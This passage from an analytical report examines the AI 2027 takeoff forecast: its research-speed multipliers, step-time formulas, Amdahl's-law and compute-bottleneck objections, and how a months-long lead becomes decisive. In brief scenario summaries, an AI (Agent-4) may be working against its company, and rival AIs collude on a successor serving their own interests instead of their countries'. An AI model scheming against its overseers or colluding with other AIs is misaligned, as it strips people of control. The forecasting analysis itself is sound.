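AI keeps improving during each step, so dividing by the multiplier at the start would overestimate how long the step takes. In the simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. Halfway from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, for example, it is about 11 (the square root of 5 × 25).

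Kokotajlo and Lifland give no formula for the resulting time, so the one below is this report's own reconstruction. Let *H* be the human-only time, *m*₁ and *m*₂ the multipliers at the start and end, and *x* the fraction of the work already done. The multiplier at that point is *m*₁ × (*m*₂/*m*₁)^*x*, and a small piece of work d*x* takes *H* d*x* divided by that multiplier. Adding up the pieces from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 gives

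*T* = (*H*/*m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁).

The first factor is the time the step would take if the AI stopped improving, and the rest corrects for the rise in the multiplier. In the first step, 4 years of human research would take 0.8 years at five times human speed, and the correction halves that to 0.40.

| Step | Median human-only time | Multiplier | Formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
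| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of 0) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |
| All three | 118 years | | 0.85 years | |

The first row differs because the formula uses a median human-only time of 4 years, which leaves out the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to 3.4 years, the figure in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, and the result becomes 0.34. The formula also gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years for this step, compared with the published 0.95, so the reconstruction probably closely matches the authors' code.

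The published 80% interval for the second step is 0.04 to 56 years, but the formula gives 0.04 to about 6, so the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The forecast's interval for the arrival of the superintelligent AI researcher ends in 2034, which would be impossible if this step alone had a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 56 years.

The simulated medians for the individual steps add up to about nine months, but the published median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. The median for the whole is higher than the sum because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and a long delay at any one step makes the whole takeoff long.

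Takeoff speeds up in this forecast because research speed grows faster than the amount of research each step requires. The time humans alone would need grows about fivefold from each step to the next, but average research speed goes from 10 times the human pace in the first step to 64 in the second and nearly 600 in the third. The third step would take humans 95 years and takes two months in the forecast. The first step requires the least research but takes almost half of the 0.85-year total, because AI speeds up research least at that stage.

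Since the result depends on work divided by speed, errors in the two can also cancel. Another commenter on the essay thought the multipliers were too high but the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

### How fast returns diminish

The parameter *r*, the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of total research effort, determines whether progress accelerates without more chips. Suppose AIs do all the research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort makes them twice as good. Doubling it again takes twice as much work, which they can now do in the same time. If *r* is 2, the first doubling makes them four times as good, so the next takes half as long. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

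Kokotajlo and Lifland derived *r* from their guess that it would take 5 years to get from an AI that matches the median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher. Going from 10 years of research to 15 is about 0.6 doublings. Based on their survey of friends at AI companies, they estimate that this gain in ability multiplies research speed by about 5, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an *r* of about 4. If the same gain took 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be 2.3. If they had used the survey's factor of 3.25 for research taste alone, as they did to get the multiplier of 250, *r* would be 2.9.

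So the 4 is their guess about human-only time in another form, and can't support it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the team's account of its rebuilt model, says the old model "crudely estimated" *r*, and gives its values as 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. The lower value fits the step to superintelligence, where the multiplier rises eightfold with just under two doublings of effort. Progress accelerates with either value, though the team has since lowered its estimate of the acceleration.

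The approach comes from Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess for *r* was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time of their forecast. They say 2 is well within their range of uncertainty. But in their model, with an *r* of 2, the same fivefold gain would take humans 12 years instead of 5, and the step to the superintelligent AI researcher would take 89 years instead of 19. With an *r* of 1.2, they would take 28 and about 520 years. If the multipliers stay at 25 and 250, the second step would last about 1.4 years with an *r* of 2 and eight years with an *r* of 1.2, instead of under four months.

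They defend a higher *r* by questioning how Davidson measures progress. He mainly looks at efficiency, such as how much less training compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match an AI from 2015. They would also ask how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025, which could be a far larger number. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. If old methods can never reach some new abilities, the improvement can't be expressed as a finite amount of compute. Davidson doubles his *r* to allow for this, but they think doubling is not enough.

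The authors are probably right that efficiency alone understates progress, but it's harder to see how to get a number from their argument. If some improvements are worth an infinite amount of compute, this measure can justify almost any *r*, and the authors acknowledge that such gains are difficult to measure. The result therefore still depends mostly on a guess that the human-only time is fairly short.

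### The FutureSearch forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters at FutureSearch, Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge, about the first two steps. Their combined median for getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, with a range of 0 to 2.1, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three of them also forecast the step to the superintelligent AI researcher, assuming the superhuman one arrived in 2027. Their median was 1 year, with a range of 0.1 to 2.1, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate was again 0.3.

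For the second step, the three forecasters' median estimate of the human-only time was 11.5 years (1.75 to 27), compared with 19 in the takeoff forecast. They thought there was less work to do but still expected it to take about three times as long with AI. Dividing their median human-only time by their median time with AI gives an average speedup of 11.5, less than half the takeoff forecast's multiplier of 25 at the start of this step. A ratio of medians from three people is weak evidence, but it suggests that they doubted the multipliers more than the human-only times.

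In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) note that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to produce results, and that researchers need a lot of context about their organisation and colleagues. They think AI 2027 accounts for this but may underestimate how much it slows progress. They also doubt that many leading companies would devote most of their resources to internal AI use while consumer revenue is growing, and they expect governments to have more time to intervene. Overall, they forecast these developments much later than AI 2027 does.

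Kokotajlo and Lifland had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so all the spread in their takeoff dates comes from the human-only times. They also left out growth in compute. This makes little difference to a one-year takeoff, but it makes the slowest outcomes hard to take literally, because a company that needed several decades to reach superintelligence would keep buying new chips throughout.

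## How a head start of a few months becomes decisive in the scenario

The forecast's median step times add up to 0.85 years, so a company that starts three months late trails by almost a third of the takeoff. OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival by about three months for most of the scenario, and a lead of that length represents more and more progress as research accelerates.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

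The table collects the leads, lags and compute shares in AI 2027, up to the racing ending.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | How far rivals are behind | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | | Other companies: 3 to 9 months | |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | | |
| Mid-2026 | | DeepCent: about 6 months | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and almost half of that works for DeepCent |
| January 2027 | 3 | | |
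| February 2027 | | China steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent |
| March 2027 | 4 | | |
| June 2027 | 10 | | |
| July 2027 | | Other American companies: about 6 months | |
| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent: 2 months, with a multiplier of 10 | OpenBrain 20%, China 10%, all American companies together 70% |
| September 2027 | 50 | DeepCent: 2 months | |
| November 2027 | | DeepCent: 3 months | |

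The six-month gap for the American companies in July is an inference from the AIs they release that month, which come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that companies often take a few months to release what they have built, so the gap between the laboratories may be smaller than the gap between their products.

DeepCent cuts its lag from six months to two largely through espionage. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Using an insider's administrator access, they copy about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers, finishing in less than two hours. Anyone with the weights can run the model, so DeepCent now has an AI that can triple the pace of research, although it still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own chips.

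OpenBrain responds by closing many of its data centres' fast connections, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. Until August, one spy keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing, including the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent's AIs have a multiplier of 10 in August. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, they would have been about as good as OpenBrain's in February, with a multiplier of 3 or 4.

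American companies other than OpenBrain together own half the world's AI compute, but they compete with each other. China has a much smaller supply but has pooled most of it. According to AI 2027's footnotes, 60% of China's compute is at one protected site by August 2027, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere.

The absolute numbers in the footnotes are less consistent. The protected site is listed as having the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Based on the shares in the table, OpenBrain should have about 17 million, but a footnote about Agent-4 lists 100 million for the project. The mismatch matters little here because the story's reasoning about the race uses the shares.

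### What three months are worth

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as OpenBrain, three months later. The delay stays constant, but the rival always lacks the progress OpenBrain made in the last three months, and that amount grows as the multiplier rises. Three months of research are worth 1.25 human-only years at a multiplier of 5, 6.25 years at 25, and 62.5 years at 250.

These figures assume that the multiplier stays constant for three months. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast it rises quickly, so a leader that has just reached a multiplier of 250 spent most of the previous three months well below that. If the multiplier rises between milestones, as in their simulation, the gaps are smaller at first.

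| When the leader reaches | Leader's multiplier | Multiplier of a rival three months behind | Gap in human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 29 | 18 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 67 | 106 |

The last row matches the step times of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years. When the leader reaches superintelligence, a rival three months (0.25 years) behind still has to complete the last 0.09 years of the second step and all of the third. The rival therefore has a superhuman AI researcher but is about a month away from a superintelligent one.

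A rival only two months behind would almost have reached the superintelligent AI researcher by then, with a multiplier of about 200. One six months behind would be just short of the superhuman AI researcher, and one nine months behind would have a multiplier of about 6, not much better than a superhuman coder's. A rival's position at the end therefore varies widely across the story's opening range of three to nine months.

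In human-only years, though, these rivals are all about equally far behind, at 97 to 117 years. The last step, which none of them has started, accounts for 95 of those years, and that 95 is the least well argued number in the forecast. Because research has diminishing returns, a lead of 106 human-only years also improves the leader's AI by less than a century of progress at today's rate would. The milestones and multipliers give a better idea of the difference in ability.

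The story's numbers fit a simple delay fairly well. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. On the forecast's path, going from 10 to 25 also takes just under two months. AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its shortage of chips, but the delay alone would explain the difference in multipliers. The chip shortage might instead explain why DeepCent can't close the gap after stealing Agent-2.

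### Where the story departs from a simple delay

For a few months' head start to become decisive in this way, several things have to be true:

- The rival follows the same path at the same pace, with neither fewer chips nor a better approach of its own.
- Neither ideas nor model weights leak.
- The rival can't catch up by imitation, for example by studying the leader's products or skipping experiments that the leader has shown to be useless.
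- The leader doesn't pause.
- The leader can turn its better AI into power before the rival gets the same AI.

AI 2027 relaxes the first condition in OpenBrain's favour: DeepCent has fewer chips, and its lag grows from two months to three by November. The theft and the spies relax the second condition in China's favour. The calendar lag can therefore change a lot, in either direction, within half a year.

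Imitation helps rivals less as the scenario goes on. A follower usually has an easier job than a pioneer because it knows which approaches worked, and in early 2026 several competitors release models that match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0. But OpenBrain then keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, which leaves rivals less to copy. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, and no rival gains ground by learning from it. This is one of the scenario's more favourable assumptions for OpenBrain, since rivals could study the answers of an AI far ahead of their own.

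In the other ending of AI 2027, the leader, OpenBrain, slows down. Its oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to do so in October 2027 because the company's best AI, Agent-4, may be working against it. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but which speeds up research only 20-fold. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

DeepCent had been two months behind, and catching up took it about two months. If a rival simply follows the leader's path with a delay, each month the leader stands still shortens its lead by a month, however much research that month represents. A faster takeoff widens the gap in ability, but the rival also closes it faster, so a lead that looks enormous in years of human-only research is quite fragile. A company with a three-month lead can spend at most three months on extra safety work before it loses the lead,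 even if its AI is ahead by several milestones' worth of human research.

OpenBrain gets its lead back with help from the government. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five biggest American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. On the forecast's path, going from 150 to 200 takes about five days, so the new lead is much shorter than the old one. American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40% at this point, which could lengthen the lead.

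### Turning better AI into power

A research lead is decisive only if the leader can use it in time. In AI 2027, American defence officials wonder in August 2027 whether a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. The Chinese government fears that small differences in AI will soon mean critical gaps in military capability. By November, China's leader thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change, and he offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the president agrees.

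Yet in both endings, the United States fails to defeat China before China has superhuman AI of its own. In the racing ending, DeepCent's next model is mildly superhuman by early 2028. Both countries spend that year building weapons, and in 2029 their AIs negotiate a joint successor that serves the AIs' interests rather than those of either country. In the slowdown ending, the two AIs also make a deal, and the American one gets most of the resources in space because it and its allies are stronger. The lead in that ending brings a better bargain, but much less than the victory the officials had in mind.

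One obstacle is that factories don't speed up as much as research. AI 2027 estimates that an independent economy of robots would double in size about once a year. At that rate, an economy that started three months before another would be only 19% larger. A leader with better AI could design better robots and grow faster, but it would still have to build them. Hacking avoids this problem because it needs no new factories, but in the story China has time to prepare for it. American cyberattacks after the theft of Agent-2 fail to do serious damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

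OpenBrain's lead matters sooner against other American companies, for political reasons. In July 2027, those companies ask for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. In the slowdown ending, the government shuts down the five biggest competitors' projects. OpenBrain doesn't need a multiplier of 250 or 2,000 to benefit in this way, because it only has to be clearly ahead when the government picks a company to back.

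This all depends on OpenBrain's large lead. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in December 2025 that he no longer expects any company to lead by that much. On the forecast's path, a shorter lead would still amount to a lot of research. When the leader reached superintelligence, a rival one month behind would have a research speedup multiplier of about 430 and be about 70 years of human-only research short of it. But the leader would have only that month to use its advantage, and pausing that long to check whether its AI was safe would use up the whole lead.

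## Spring 2025: the objection that the slowest tasks limit the whole

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the most that a process can gain when only some of its parts get faster. Suppose a tenth of a researcher's time goes on a task that AI can't help with. Even if AI reduced everything else to no time at all, that tenth would remain, so the research couldn't go more than 10 times faster. If a share *p* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

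1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/*p*. The table applies this limit to the four multipliers.

| Multiplier | Most work that can stay at human speed | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 8 hours |
| 25 | 4% | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 250 | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

The true limits are tighter, since the rest of the work would take some time too.

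In April 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, applied this reasoning to the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He praised the forecast's thoroughness but thought its picture of AI research was too simple. Besides choosing and running experiments, companies collect and clean data, design tests for their models, manage large training runs, evaluate safety and do "vibe checks", in which people use a model to see how it feels. Subjects such as law and business planning may each need their own training data and way of judging answers, probably with help from experts. Without a good way to judge answers to subjective questions, for example, a company can't quickly improve its models at them, however fast the rest of its research goes.

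Newman added that in practice the law often starts to matter at speedups as small as 2. He called a multiplier of 2,000 "pricing to perfection" because it leaves almost no room for a task that AI can neither speed up nor avoid.

### Better experiments as a way around slow tasks

Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard this objection before they published, and they replied to it in their forecast. They ask the reader to imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at running them. If the company learns three times as much from each experiment, it progresses three times as fast without running any more of them, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 2 when running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster.

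The reply works because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas a company that chooses its experiments better can make the same algorithmic progress with fewer of them. A slow task matters less if the company has to do it less often. This applies to tasks repeated for each experiment, such as writing its code, but not to tasks repeated for each new model, such as checking whether the model is safe to use.

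Newman answered that progress is "not simply the product" of progress in each activity, so a gain in one can't always make up for a lack of progress in another. He also expected AI to be able to run experiments long before it could choose them well. The forecast assumes the same order, so the AI in the authors' example has the opposite strengths to a superhuman coder. Their reply therefore does little to defend the multiplier of 5.

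In the comments on the essay, Lifland acknowledged that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one the forecast had answered. But he disagreed that research taste would come much later than coding, and pointed to early signs that AI could learn it. He also considered taste a fairly general skill that multiplies the value of all the other work.

### The reply from the definitions

Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is no real help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

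Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this couldn't happen with a superhuman AI researcher. By definition, such an AI does the best human researcher's whole job 30 times faster. Even if it were only as good as a person at the 10 difficult activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000.

Greenblatt also compared AI research with pure mathematics, which involves many different tasks too. He would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster if each of the 1,000 best mathematicians had a billion digital copies running 1,000 times faster. AI research differs in needing a lot of computing power, so Greenblatt concluded that anyone who expects a low ceiling on the speedup after full automation has to argue from scarce compute, which is a separate dispute.

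Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt, though he stressed that the forecast was very uncertain. Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, whereas Greenblatt thought the AI would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. Greenblatt later softened this to being competitive with the best human experts at nearly everything. One of the forecast's authors added that the AI could be worse than people at a few activities, but not many and not by much, or it couldn't do the whole job 30 times faster.

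This answers the objection to the multiplier of 25 by making the milestone harder to reach. If an AI doesn't count as a superhuman AI researcher until it has mastered the most awkward task in the job, that task delays the milestone instead of lowering the multiplier. Greenblatt suggested that Newman really disagreed with the estimate of how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to that milestone. Newman largely agreed, and thought the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years was unreasonably short if the definition covered everything that goes into better models.

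The objection can still lengthen the forecast when it is moved in this way. Doubling the median human-only time for the first step, from 4 years to 8, would lengthen that step from 0.4 years to 0.8. It would also lengthen the next step from 0.3 years to about 0.8, because the forecast calculates the second gap from the first. Together the two steps would take 1.6 years instead of 0.7, with every multiplier unchanged.

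Lifland expected the first gap to be short because coding projects that take people months are also vague and hard to evaluate until they are finished, so an AI that can complete them must already have much of the judgement that research requires. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would have to be close to human-level general intelligence, and that people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. That would be a reason to expect takeoff to start later, but the forecast takes the starting date as given.

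### Tasks outside the researcher's job

The definition covers less than Greenblatt's summary suggests. Lifland said it was meant to include everything a company's researchers and engineers do to improve their AIs' research abilities. He was inclined to leave out work that other people do, especially data collection, though he wasn't sure. If that work is left out, an AI could meet the definition while the company still waited for people to supply data.

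Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease this problem, and Greenblatt thought companies ultimately wouldn't need data from people. Physical work is another exception. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* listed jobs that need a technician, such as replacing chips and cables that fail during a training run.

Tasks that remain slow would have little effect on the multiplier of 25. The five people whose interviews helped to set it were estimating the overall pace of progress, so they could allow for any slow tasks they knew of. But the increase from 25 to 250 rests on the assumption that no task stays slow.

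Suppose 1% of the original work stays at human speed. At a multiplier of 25, research takes 4% of the time humans would need, with the slow work taking 1% and everything else 3%. Making everything else 10 times faster cuts the total to 1.3%, which is a multiplier of 77 instead of 250. Making it another 8 times faster raises the multiplier to 96 instead of 2,000. A task small enough to overlook at the second milestone could therefore prevent most of the later acceleration. Nobody in the exchange established whether such a task exists.

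### What Newman withdrew and what he kept

In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once AI had reached each milestone. He had misunderstood how much the milestones covered, and he said he might instead raise his estimate of the time needed to reach them.

He had also argued from Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when you allow for this. Kokotajlo thought this was a reasonable criticism of the forecast's dates. Greenblatt pointed out that unexpected problems would delay human researchers too, so they cancel out of the multiplier and affect only the human-only times. Newman conceded that AI had recently progressed much faster than most people expected, which counted against applying the law here.

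But he still found the highest speedups hard to believe, though he admitted that his intuition could be wrong and that he had no strong evidence. He questioned how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether research could go so much faster with roughly the same compute, human data and human experts.

A commenter on the follow-up argued, as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* does, that if a worse staff would slow a company down a lot, a better one should speed it up a lot. The commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's compute but only 300 ordinary researchers, working 100 times slower. Newman replied that his doubts came largely from activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

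Amdahl's law supports him here because it isn't symmetrical. If 10% of the work always takes the same time, making the rest 100 times slower makes the whole about 90 times slower, but making it 100 times faster makes the whole only about 9 times faster. The slow company is therefore good evidence for a large speedup only if hardly any of the work has a fixed duration, which is the point in dispute.

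Newman wanted somebody to write down everything that goes into making a new model. Lifland said he had spent a lot of time thinking about the sub-tasks early in the project and didn't feel it had been a great use of time. Newman and Greenblatt later helped write *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop. The report still found little research or data on what the work consists of. It cites one small study that divides the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating and studying other people's work. The study has no category for data collection, which the report counts among the engineers' tasks. The workshop's experts also disagreed about whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off. The report warns that new data may not settle this, because the two sides make different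 assumptions about how AI research works.

### The superhuman coder

Greenblatt acknowledged that his reply didn't cover the superhuman coder, which leaves much of the work to people.

In a later essay in Second Thoughts, Newman made the objection to the speedup of 5 more specific. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, he wrote, so automating 80% of their work would require AI to do a much wider range of tasks than it could in 2025. Even then, by Amdahl's law, an engineer would be at most five times as productive, and research as a whole would gain less because it also depends on compute and data. Newman concluded that a speedup of 5 requires automating much more than 80% of AI research, unless AI helps in some other way, such as by choosing better experiments.

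The forecast's own numbers lead to a similar result. Making coding 100 times faster would, on its own, make research five times faster only if coding originally took up about 81% of the total time. If it took up half, research would go only twice as fast, and the company would need a further 2.5-fold speedup from other sources.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast lists gains, such as flexible prioritization and less waste, that are real ways around Amdahl's law, since they use easily produced code to get more from each chip. But the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 depends on guesses about how much these gains would help, and people would still have to decide which experiments get the chips. The objection is therefore considerably stronger against that multiplier than against the superhuman AI researcher's 25.

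Greenblatt doubted this would make a huge difference to the overall forecast. Halving the multiplier from 5 to 2.5 would lengthen the first step from 0.4 years to about 0.6, which would add nearly three months to a takeoff of about ten months but leave the later steps unchanged.

### Data work and judgement

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, drew on his own work to make a related argument in *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025. He wrote that research could accelerate as much as AI 2027 predicts only if the sole obstacles were inefficient use of compute and the difficulty of implementing ideas. He thinks researchers make progress largely by looking through data, building intuitions and starting big runs on a hunch.

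Lambert's main example is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Teams train many versions of a model, and sometimes merge them, to add new skills without damaging old ones. While building Tülu 3, a set of open models, he and his colleagues found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He also doubts that AI supervisors could notice problems with a model's manner, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery that spring.

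Luck may not favour human researchers. A company whose AIs could try thousands of small datasets should make more lucky finds, provided the AIs can tell which results matter. AI already speeds up some of the data work. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself. This is a single anecdote about quantity, though, and Lambert's main concern is judging quality.

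A superhuman AI researcher would have that judgement by definition, so Lambert's argument is mostly about whether current training methods, which reward models for improving narrow scores, can produce one. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher will require a scientific advance. Someone who agreed with Lambert would put that chance much higher and would probably expect the advance to take longer. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The brake would slow human researchers too, so in the forecast it would lengthen the human-only times without lowering the multipliers.

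By March 2026, Lambert thought AI was already automating engineering. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicted that it would also take over basic research on models, including choices about their settings and architecture. But he still expected progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He argued that AI agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He estimated that over 90% of the challenge of good post-training is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance.

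Lambert uses Amdahl's law to explain why human supervision would limit the gains. A researcher gets a lot out of directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day for them. He expects AIs to run into the same problem eventually. The limit on human supervision applies most clearly to a superhuman coder, because humans still choose the experiments.

### Learning that has to happen in the world

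Some delays would remain no matter how good the researcher was. Newman's example in Second Thoughts is Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which has spent years testing cars on real roads and fixing what went wrong. When Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars crowded in at night and honked at each other. Evidently nobody on the development team had foreseen this. AI 2027 leaves no time to discover such problems, so its AIs have to become superhuman at business strategy with little chance to run a business, and at biology with little help from biologists.

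Greenblatt replied that workers who are ten times faster can do ten years of work in one year if nothing in their environment holds them up, but a field trial does hold them up. AI research suffers less from such delays than most fields, because a company can test research ideas on its own computers. The problem is more serious for artificial superintelligence, which has to be far better than people at every cognitive task. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence.

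Lifland expects highly capable AIs to learn new fields from very little data, which would reduce the need for trials, and good simulations could replace some of the remaining ones. But the forecast allows only 0.16 years, about two months, for the step from the superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. If the company had to finish that step with a three-month real-world trial, the step would take more than twice as long, and a higher multiplier wouldn't shorten the trial.

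## 2025: whether scarce experiment compute caps the speedup

Greenblatt's reply to Newman left one argument for a low ceiling on research speed. Even if AIs do all of a researcher's work, they still need chips to test their ideas. A company that automates research could gain the equivalent of thousands of researchers almost at once, but it would have to wait for more chips, so the extra researchers might end up queuing for the same computers.

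Deep learning research is unusually dependent on compute. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated that a company doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research in general. They considered this good for economic growth, because investment can increase the supply of capital much faster than the supply of scientists. But the AI 2027 takeoff forecast holds compute fixed, which makes this dependence a reason to expect slower progress.

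### Epoch AI's case and the authors' replies

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised the problem in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch had earlier estimated that, if researchers' effort were the only thing that mattered, AIs improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would have about an even chance of making progress accelerate. Erdil and Barnett think effort is probably not the only thing that matters. They expect research to need both thought and experimental data, so a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

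They point out that among the areas of software Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each currently three- to fourfold a year. They concede that this alone doesn't show how far good researchers could make up for missing experiments. They also argue that programming tools have already automated a lot of research work with only modest gains, but acknowledge that this is weaker evidence because it mainly concerns how different research tasks limit each other.

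The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of it for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories. At that value, they write, the acceleration would fade before algorithms became even ten times more efficient. They stress that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

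Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in their forecast that they had already allowed for scarce compute, and that *r* would probably stay well above 1 even so. They referred readers to Tom Davidson for the details. They also cited their survey of eight friends, which assumed a fixed compute budget, and the high pay of top researchers. Finally, they argued that AI models have kept getting better for a fixed amount of compute, though they noted that some of this comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. This last argument gives them little support, because even if the compute for each model was fixed, companies found the improvements while their compute for experiments was growing several-fold a year.

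### How a shortage of one input produces a ceiling

Economists often describe production with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *L* be research labour and *K* experiment compute, each as a multiple of what the company has now. The pace of research is then

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *α* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed *α*^(1/*ρ*). If compute and labour have equal weights, this ceiling is

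2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

At the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, ten times as much labour would make research 2.4 times faster, a hundred times as much 3.7 times faster, and a thousand times as much 4.5 times faster. No amount of labour would make it much more than five times faster.

The table is this report's own illustration. It assumes equal weights and gives the elasticity at which each of the forecast's multipliers would be the maximum speedup.

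| Ceiling on research speed | Elasticity (*σ*) | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.43 |
| 25 | 0.82 | −0.22 |
| 250 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | −0.09 |

With the elasticity for factories, the ceiling would therefore be just high enough for the superhuman coder's multiplier and too low for the other three. But the ceiling rises eightyfold as the elasticity goes from 0.82 to 0.92, and researchers probably can't measure the elasticity of AI research that precisely.

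These elasticities are also minimums, because research reaches the ceiling only with unlimited labour. Superhuman AI researchers would supply about 900 times as much labour as the human staff. At an elasticity of 0.82, that would make research only about nine times faster. Getting to 25 would take an elasticity of about 0.97. (At exactly 1, the pace would be the square root of 900, or 30.)

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, raising that weight from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 17 to 2.3.

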